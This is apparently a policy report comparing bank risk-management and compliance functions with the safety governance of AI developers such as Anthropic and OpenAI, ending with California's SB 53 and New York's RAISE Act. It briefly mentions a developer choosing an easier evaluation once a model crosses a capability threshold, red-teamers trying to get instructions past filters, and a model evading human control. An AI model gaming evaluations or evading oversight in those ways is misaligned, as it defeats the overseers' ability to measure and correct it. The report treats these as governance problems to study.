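Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review that April criticizing both the bank and its own supervision.

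The bank had internal limits on how much value it could lose if interest rates rose, and it had breached them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its model to assume that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk without the bank selling any bonds. It also removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose further.

Around the same time, the bank lost its chief risk officer, and it had none for about eight months in 2022. During that period it had nobody of that rank to object while interest rates were rising. But the vacancy cannot have been the root cause, because the bank had been breaking its limits for years while someone held the post. Senior managers could have reduced the risk at any point, and the board could have ordered them to. The Federal Reserve found that the board did not get adequate information and did not hold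 managers to account.

Examiners also knew about many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, but the examiners were slow to force it to correct them. The Federal Reserve had also relaxed its requirements for banks of this size in 2019. The review estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. Poor management, slow supervision and weaker rules were therefore all present, although the lack of a stricter liquidity rule does not excuse managers who ignored their own interest-rate limits.

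### Limits of the comparison with AI developers

Some lessons from these cases apply outside banking. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both responded to exceeding a risk limit by changing how they measured the risk. An AI developer could do the same by choosing an easier evaluation after a model crosses a capability threshold. Credit Suisse's committee needed a deadline and someone with the authority to enforce it, and a developer's committee would too.

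The case for numerical limits is harder to apply to AI developers. A bank can check its value-at-risk model against daily trading results. If losses exceed the model's 99 percent estimate on ten days in a hundred, the model is probably wrong. AI developers have no long record of catastrophic misuse to check their estimates against. They can measure whether a model solves a set of biology tasks, but they can't use past losses to convert the score into a probability of an attack. An AI risk officer will therefore often have to object on weaker evidence than the $6.3 billion estimate that JPMorgan's staff dismissed.

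Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money. This capital absorbs losses when the risk staff are wrong. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion and still reported a record annual profit for 2012. An AI developer with plenty of capital could compensate some victims of a disaster but could not reverse the deaths. A bank can sometimes tolerate a limit breach while it negotiates with a client, but a developer facing a possible catastrophe has much less reason to wait. Capital rules also make it more expensive for a bank to take more risk, so its risk officer can point to an immediate cost. Developers face no equivalent charge for releasing a more dangerous model.

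Large American banks also have government examiners who work with them continuously, can demand internal documents and can order changes. AI developers have no such examiners to catch dangers that their own risk staff miss or fail to act on. This difference matters less than it might seem, because examiners did not follow up reports of JPMorgan's limit breaches and acted too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank. The studies of bank risk functions depend on legally required disclosures, so researchers would struggle to repeat them on AI developers. Even if the dozen or so developers with safety frameworks published everything, they would be too few to reveal an effect of the size that Ellul and Yerramilli found.

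## How does box-checking crowd out risk judgment?

Managers can confirm that a check took place far more easily than they can tell whether a judgment was good. If pay, audits and blame all depend on completed checks, staff will spend time on checks that they could have spent looking for dangers nobody has listed. Much of this extra work is defensive compliance, which is checking and documenting done mainly to protect staff or the firm from blame. Risk managers do it too, since they also have forms to complete and limits to report against.

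### Completed checks are visible

Suppose a risk manager's work cuts the chance of a disaster at her firm from 2 percent a year to 1 percent. This raises the firm's chance of getting through ten years without a disaster from about 82 percent to about 90 percent. The firm will probably avoid a disaster either way, so the board cannot tell from the firm's history whether she halved the risk or achieved nothing. It can see how much the firm spent on her work and which launches she delayed. By contrast, a compliance officer who carried out 200 checks can show the board a dated form for each one.

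Directors may know that forms are a poor measure of safety but still rely on them when setting budgets and bonuses, because they have little else to compare.

### Blame falls on whoever skipped a step

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, Power (2004) distinguished between primary and secondary risk. When an accountant audits a company, the primary risk is that the accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argued that professions, companies and government bodies were spending more and more of their effort on secondary risk.

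An officer might postpone a required form to investigate a strange test result. If something later goes wrong, an investigator will easily notice that the form is missing and may blame her for it, even if the form would have made no difference. If she instead completes the form and ignores the result, she can show that she did everything the firm required. Power thought such behaviour was completely rational for the individual, so telling staff to use their judgment is unlikely to change it.

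Defensive work can also make information less useful. Power gives the example of university references, which became blander as academics worried more about the consequences of what they wrote, so employers hired consultants to find out about candidates instead. A risk report can deteriorate in the same way if its author adds so many disclaimers that nobody can tell what she thinks.

Power bases his argument on his observation of British institutions, and he gives no figures for how much time staff spend protecting themselves. He also concedes that the distinction between primary and secondary risk is less clear for a firm whose main asset is its reputation. Such a firm has a commercial reason to care about secondary risk, and it may sometimes have to deal with the primary risk to protect its reputation.

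### Auditors test what is documented

After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, told the public inquiry that safety audits "tended to chase paper trails" rather than check what was happening in practice (quoted in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Holden suggested that some auditors lacked the skill to do more and that others thought a compliance audit was all anyone wanted. The auditors seldom asked whether the railway's safety plan was adequate.

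An auditor has to support each finding with evidence that a colleague would accept. A signature is enough to show that a manager approved a test, but to show that the test was good, the auditor needs to understand the subject about as well as the people who designed it.

American law often reduces a company's liability for an employee's lawbreaking if the company had an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec (2003) argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that companies can easily copy the outward signs of such a program, while courts and regulators struggle to tell whether it works. In one harassment case she cites, the employer won because it had a policy, a two-hour training session, and a complaint procedure that the plaintiff had not used. Honest companies then have to buy the same policies and training, because without them they will look negligent when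 an employee eventually breaks the law.

Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the programs recommended in federal sentencing guidelines deter illegal conduct, and none showed that they did. In the most recent, the programs had no effect on companies' overall record of workplace-safety violations, but companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeat violations. The researchers speculated that some managers were using the programs as window-dressing. Companies may also have built up their programs after regulators caught them. The evidence is more than twenty years old and does not show that compliance work displaced anyone's judgment, but it suggests that a company can have all the recommended features and be no more law-abiding.

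### Attention goes to listed hazards

A hazard on a form usually has an owner, a deadline and a box for the result. Other hazards have no owner or deadline, so someone has to notice them and then find time to deal with them. Lists can also make it harder to see which of the listed hazards matter. Haddon-Cave complained that minor hazards got the same attention as catastrophic ones in military safety documents.

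*The risk management of nothing* (Power, 2009) applied a similar criticism to banks after the financial crisis. Many had adopted enterprise risk management, which is supposed to let a firm consider all its risks together. Power argued that it followed "the logic of the audit trail" and preserved the boundaries between risks when it should have challenged them. For example, one department might confirm that a bank's mortgage lending is within its limit, and another that the bank can borrow enough to fund itself. Even if both are right, a fall in house prices can make the loans go bad and scare off the bank's lenders at the same time.

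Power argues that enterprise risk management gave banks security that was at best limited to certain conditions and at worst illusory. His paper is an essay, so it does not establish how much this contributed to the financial crisis.

### The economics of rewarding what can be measured

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model the same problem formally in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using teachers as an example. If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, they may work harder on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Critics of such schemes would rather pay teachers a fixed salary, and the paper shows that they can be right.

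In their model, a worker receives a fixed salary plus a rate of pay, α, for each unit of measured performance. With a single measured task, the total gain to the firm and the worker is

B − C − ½rα²σ²

where B is the value of the work to the firm and C is the cost of the effort to the worker. The last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain. It rises with the rate of pay, with r, the worker's dislike of risk, and with σ², the amount of random error in the measurement. The larger the error, the lower the best rate of pay, but with only one task it never falls all the way to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed salary depends on the worker having more than one task.

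Suppose an employee has one task the firm can measure and one it cannot, and she cares only about how much she works in total, not how she divides her effort between them. She will put her next hour into whichever task pays more, so any bonus for the measured task draws her away from the other, even if the other is more valuable to the firm. A fixed salary may therefore be best, provided she is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

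A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A safety officer has ten days before a product launch. Working through the firm's checklist removes one point of expected loss a day for the first four days and nothing after that. An open-ended search for other dangers removes 0.6 points a day for as long as she continues.

| Days on listed checks | Days on open-ended search | Points of expected loss removed |
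|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 6.0 |

If the firm rewards only checking, she spends all ten days on it, perhaps repeating checks or adding documentation for the last six, and removes 4 points. The best split between checking and search removes 7.6. An officer who only searched would remove more than one who only checked, but less than the best split, because checks are worth more than search for the first four days.

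The firm could pay the employee a fixed salary and ask her to use her judgment. But she might then neglect the checks as well, and the firm would lose the 4 points it was sure of. The firm could also cap checking at four days. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat such constraints as a substitute for bonuses when performance is hard to measure.

The firm could also hire two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it should give the tasks easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, and give the first worker stronger incentives. This is an economic argument for separating compliance from risk management, and it applies even if the two jobs involve no conflict of interest. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume the firm knows the search is valuable and wants it done. In practice, a manager looking for savings may cut the searcher's job first, because nobody can see what the searcher prevents.

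### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during air-to-air refuelling, and a hot air duct had ignited it. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Since 2002, regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case, a document that identifies the serious hazards and argues, with evidence, that they are under control. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

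According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot duct, Hazard H73. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team, which had not read the reports carefully, later classed H73 as "Tolerable".

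Haddon-Cave found that the people involved in the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption reduced the safety case to paperwork. They also left out the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who were the people most likely to disagree, and very few of them knew the work existed. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

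MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe. The description is fair, but the Nimrod team also did the paperwork badly. A compliance officer with no knowledge of aircraft could have refused to sign off a safety case with 40 percent of its hazards open. QinetiQ's approval broke the relevant regulations and standards, and the project team did not follow its own safety plan. Stricter compliance could have stopped the sign-off in 2004. It would have been less useful against the later decision to call H73 tolerable, because the paperwork for that decision was completed properly but the judgment was bad.

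Other causes included design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the defence logistics organization's effort to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he later called invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. The inquiry led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the part of the ministry that buys and maintains equipment, credits the review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety, though it is assessing its own department.

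### The case for checklists and firm rules

A firm rule is harder to argue away than a judgment. Suppose a product manager wants to launch a product, but a rule forbids any launch before the team has tested the finished version. He has to run the test, break the rule or ask someone to change it. If the standard is only that the risk must be acceptable, he can try to persuade the risk manager that it is, and if he fails, he can try again later. Credit Suisse's risk committee, which asked for better terms from Archegos without setting a firm deadline, could have benefited from a firm rule.

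Outsiders can also enforce precise rules more easily. A regulator can check whether a company ran a test by 1 June, but can seldom prove that a judgment was unreasonable. This is one objection to vague wording in AI safety frameworks. Rules still need someone willing to enforce them, as JPMorgan's hundreds of limit breaches showed.

Regulators can use both rules and judgment. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen recommended both prescriptive rules, which specify what a company must do, and goal-setting rules, which specify what it must achieve. Wilkinson, in a review of a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, notes that Britain and Australia both adopted this combination.

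Surgery provides some of the best evidence on whether checklists save lives. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the instruments and sponges afterwards. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and major complications from 11 to 7 percent. The study had no separate control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain part of the change. Staff also knew that researchers were watching them.

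In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied a much larger group, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall to a 3 percent rise in the odds of death. The checklists may therefore have had a useful benefit in Ontario, but a smaller one than Haynes and colleagues found.

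Ontario's patients had a lower death rate to begin with, so there was less room for improvement. The hospitals in the first study had also volunteered and received help with the checklist, whereas Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. They reported using it in nearly all operations. In an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that surgical teams had probably not really used it. If he was right, staff were ticking the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. The researchers did not observe the operations, so they could not test his explanation.

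### Testing whether compliance works

The US Department of Justice has tried to make its prosecutors look beyond the paperwork. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) sets out how prosecutors should assess a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring charges. They should ask whether the company designed the program well and gave compliance staff enough resources and authority, and whether the program works in practice. On the last point, they examine how the company tested its controls, how it investigated the misconduct, and whether it found and corrected the root cause.

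The 2024 edition of the Justice Department's corporate compliance guidance added questions about how companies manage the risks of AI, according to a department speech published on CLS Blue Sky Blog as *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. That edition was still in use in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. Under its newer enforcement policy, the department also expects companies to analyse root causes, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports.

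This approach partly answers Krawiec's objection. Prosecutors examine an actual failure and can trace what each person did, so a copied policy is less likely to impress them. However, they normally arrive after the offence, and they investigate crimes. A company that releases something dangerous without breaking the law has little to fear from these questions. A company's lawyers can also still prepare a document to answer each question in the department's guidance, even though the department says the guidance is not a checklist.

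A firm can also test outcomes itself, before anything goes wrong. A bank might send fake suspicious payments through its monitoring system and count how many its staff catch. An AI developer might pay testers to try to get forbidden instructions past its filters. These tests can show that a control does not work even when its records are perfect.

Outcome tests are less informative about rare events. If an AI developer's filters stop all 100 test attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That rate may be far too high if attackers can try thousands of times, and the calculation only holds if real attackers use methods similar to the testers'. Staff may also start to design the filters around the test, which would make it another box to check.

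### A duty to report unlisted risks

Firms can make looking for risks part of everyone's job by requiring staff to report serious dangers that no rule covers. Staff who notice such a danger then have a reason to speak up, because keeping quiet would break a rule and expose them to blame. The requirement also gives risk managers information from people who know the product better than they do.

The drawback is that staff may report everything. Power described this danger in British money-laundering law, which the press expected would lead accountants and lawyers to protect themselves by sending the authorities large numbers of reports. If a safety team receives 1,000 reports and only five are serious, it may miss all five. A firm could reduce the volume by asking each team for the three unlisted risks that worry it most and requiring a manager to reply to each. The replies would show whether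 anyone had read the reports, which was unclear for the Nimrod safety case.

People will also report more candidly if they do not expect punishment for honest mistakes. Power wanted "no-blame" environments inside organizations, and he wanted the public to accept that a reasonable judgment can turn out to be wrong. *Is risk management dangerous?* quotes his call for a proportionate response to decisions made "honestly and reasonably". He admitted that no organization has much reason to be the first to adopt this approach, since it would still face lawsuits and bad publicity when something went wrong.

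Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and suggested a more modest change for healthcare. A hospital could use a safety case to set out its risks rather than to prove to a regulator that it is acceptably safe. Staff who do not have to defend a conclusion have less reason to leave out a hazard they cannot yet control. The regulator would still need another way to decide whether the hospital was safe enough.

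## Who does this work at AI developers?

AI developers have given this work to various officers and committees, and few of the posts match the way banks divide compliance from risk management. At Anthropic, one officer does much of both jobs. OpenAI has separate people for compliance and for severe risks, but its top executives decide what to release. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI disclose less in their safety frameworks about who does the work.

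### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, makes the officer responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties, although the officer may have others.

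| Duty of the Responsible Scaling Officer | Who would usually do it at a bank |
|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy as needed | Senior management, with advice from compliance and risk staff |
| Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the risk assessments | Executives, with advice from risk management |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Compliance |
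| Oversee the policy's implementation and make sure it has enough resources | Senior management |
| Receive and deal with reports of possible noncompliance | Compliance |
| Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Compliance, often with the legal department |

The officer therefore does compliance work, risk management and some ordinary management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) could not tell from an earlier version of the policy whether the post belonged to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which advises on and challenges them. The duties on the current list fall in both lines.

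One officer decides what a rule means, approves releases under it, and receives reports that a release broke it. For example, Anthropic has to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than the models it has already analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold. If the officer decides that a new model is only slightly more capable, the officer can approve the release without an analysis. An engineer who disagrees can report a breach, but whether there was one depends on what "significantly" means, which the officer also decides.

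Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, anonymous reports normally went to the officer. Staff can now choose a different recipient, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such reports. These measures make it harder for the officer to suppress a complaint, but the officer still interprets the policy unless the board steps in.

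Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its main risk assessment, which explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Internal experts write the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, but since both must approve the report, the officer can presumably block it.

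Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The trust is an independent body that elects a majority of the board's members.

Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, so some people who could criticize the officer have seen the evidence. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give it to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown.

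A compliance or risk officer's other duties matter a great deal. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Bank supervisors don't want a head of compliance to run a business line, and leading research at an AI developer is quite similar to running one.

However, a founder is unusually hard to dismiss. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the governance plans in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, and the company expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A founder who serves as Responsible Scaling Officer can therefore annoy colleagues with less risk of losing the job, but the founder's fortune also depends on the company's growth.

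Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee as well. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Stelling and colleagues had marked Anthropic down for lacking a designated board committee on risk, so that part of their assessment is out of date.

### OpenAI's officers and committees

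OpenAI (2024) announced on 22 October 2024 that Scott Schools had become its chief compliance officer. He was previously Uber's chief ethics and compliance officer and, before that, a senior official at the US Department of Justice. The company said he would work with teams across OpenAI and with the board. It did not say whom he would report to, or whether he would check compliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The general counsel welcomed him in the announcement, so he may report through the legal department.

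Other people manage the severe risks. In 2026, OpenAI named Dylan Scandinaro its Head of Preparedness, a post responsible for leading the work under the Preparedness Framework. That work includes testing for dangerous capabilities, studying how people might misuse a model, and designing safeguards. This is risk management in the ordinary sense, but a bank would put some of it in the first line of defense, because someone who designs a safeguard is managing the risk directly, and somebody else should judge whether it is good enough.

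At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group does this work. It receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and recommends what to do next. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 percent for having an advisory committee, the highest score on that measure among the companies they studied. They gave the company only 50 percent for having people who challenge management, and noted that OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group's participation.

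The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports from the company's leaders and review their decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the committee in September 2026. He said that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of the company's commercial arm. Stulz and colleagues found that banks with risk committees did better when the members had expertise in risk, so Christiano's technical knowledge could be useful if executives bring decisions to the committee in time.

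OpenAI's safety staff may have less independence than its committees. In July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left during a wider change of leadership. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, OpenAI put its safety teams under its vice president of research and safety. An executive in charge of both can quickly settle disputes between researchers and safety staff, but also has a stake in the research succeeding. A safety employee who wants to delay a model has to persuade a boss who may have promised to finish it.

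### A study of twelve safety frameworks

For companies that publish less than Anthropic and OpenAI, the most detailed comparison comes from Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. In December 2025 they published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They come from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos, one of the scorers, was also the lead author of that proposal.

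A framework scored zero on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25 percent if it covered the subject partially with few details, and 75 percent if it gave substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. The table gives the results in percent. The four governance criteria closest to a bank's arrangements are on the right.

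| Company | Overall | All governance | Executive risk officer | Central risk function | Challenge to management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| G42 | 24 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 10 or less | 50 |
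| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 10 or less | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 or less | 10 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 or less | 0 |
| Naver | 10 | 18 | 0 | 25 | 10 or less | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 25 | 0 | 10 or less | 0 |

The criterion for a central risk function is whether one group coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero. Nvidia scored highest because its framework mentions risk management teams with the authority to intervene, although it does not specify their roles.

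G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored the same as OpenAI and Nvidia on challenge to management. Its governance board includes the general counsel, the head of technology risk and two executives for responsible AI. This brings legal and risk expertise into the same discussion, which is closer to a bank's arrangement than what most of G42's rivals have described. However, SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42's models are less capable than those of the leading developers, so it may find ambitious promises easier to make.

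The internal audit scores depend partly on what the auditors would check. G42 promised independent internal audits of compliance with its policy, but scored 25 percent because compliance audits do not establish whether the safeguards work. Microsoft scored 50 percent for placing its framework under its independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine the risks and safeguards themselves or only whether staff had followed the procedures.

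A company that copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each point would score 75 percent on governance, where the median is 20 percent, but only 39 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers could adopt governance practices from other industries but may have to invent better ways to analyse risks. The point about governance seems right for posts such as a chief risk officer or an internal auditor, which banks have had for decades.

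The study has no governance criterion for a compliance function, so we can learn little from its scores about who checks that these companies obey the law.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

A company with a low score may still have people doing this work. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three bodies that might review decisions: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Their names suggest that they covered both risk management and compliance. Version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so Stelling and colleagues lowered the company's score. The councils may still meet as often as before, but readers of the new version cannot tell which of them, if any, can stop a release.

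Microsoft's framework delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, which earned it the highest score for defining who is responsible for risks. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework does not define the officer's duties clearly enough to show whether the job is compliance, risk management or both. Employees who think the company has violated its framework can report the violation anonymously and are protected from retaliation.

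Meta's framework mentions a leadership team that takes part in risk decisions, and the company consults outside experts "where relevant". These arrangements concern risk management more than compliance. Meta scored zero for an executive risk officer, a central risk function and internal audit. As a large listed company, it certainly has internal auditors, but it is unclear whether they ever look at the safety of its models.

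xAI scored 75 percent for protecting employees who report breaches, including reports to government agencies about imminent threats to the public. It also promised to review its own adherence to the framework regularly, which is a compliance task, but did not promise that anyone independent would do it. Its framework offers little about risk management posts. It scored zero for an executive risk officer and for structured reporting of risks to senior management and the board, and 10 percent for its procedure for deciding whether to release a model.

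Published promises can also make a company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues scored the documents but did not test whether the companies did what they had promised. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, even though it had committed in its framework to sharing such results.

### How these posts compare with a bank's

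The independence of a bank's heads of risk and compliance depends largely on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. Anthropic's policy does not cover these matters for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI disclosed no such terms when it announced the appointment of its chief compliance officer. Both companies give these officers some contact with the board, but that contact is less useful if the chief executive can replace them at any time. Neither company has disclosed whether its chief executive can do so.

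The mandates are also narrower than that of a bank's risk function, which covers all material risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer's formal duties cover Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, while separate documents address legal requirements that go beyond that policy. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained no commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored only 10 percent on this measure. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework set up a dedicated workstream to find and add new categories of risk, but the version that Stelling and colleagues scored did not include one. Staff at these companies may still be looking for such risks, but the frameworks don't assign anyone to do so.

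The Responsible Scaling Officer seems to have more power to stop a decision than most bank officers, who can usually only object. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions, which creates a conflict, because a later report that a release was dangerous would also be a criticism of the officer who approved it. Some banks avoid this conflict by letting the chief risk officer veto loans but not approve them.

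JPMorgan's executives raised a limit themselves in 2012. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer cannot do this, because the board has to approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. But the officer can interpret the policy without that approval, and reading a threshold generously enough may have the same effect as raising it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so an effective refusal would have to come from the company's leaders or the board. The board has substantial formal power to reverse a decision, but the effect of a reversal depends on its timing. OpenAI can withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, although it cannot undo what they have already done with it. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, so a committee that hears about the risk only after publication can reverse very little.

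Formal powers may also weaken when using them becomes expensive. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release at Anthropic would still hold if the company missed a revenue target. Outsiders could test this more easily if they knew about earlier refusals. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain in its Risk Reports why it went ahead with its models, but not to list the releases that the Responsible Scaling Officer turned down.

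## Why do AI developers keep one document for the law and another for risk?

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI developer that breaks its own published framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a new document to comply with the law and kept their older safety framework as a voluntary policy. Both companies say the older policy can go beyond what the law requires. As a result of this split, though, California enforces the new document and not the framework each company is known for.

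### What California requires

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies in full to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. The company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the protection of model weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company.

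The company also has to describe the internal governance practices that make sure it carries all this out. The legislature did not require any particular officer or committee, so a developer can comply without a chief risk officer or a separate compliance function. The legislature also let each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can then hold the developer to them.

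The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades human control.

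The framework comes with several other duties. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

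The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million. They also added the good-faith exemption and removed the assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A risk manager who thinks a compliant release is dangerous therefore has some legal protection when she says so.

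### How New York differs

New York's governor signed the state's version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten subjects almost word for word. The main differences are these:

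| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after establishing, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
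| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Power to add requirements | Very limited | A new office can write rules and consider further reporting duties |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Not included |

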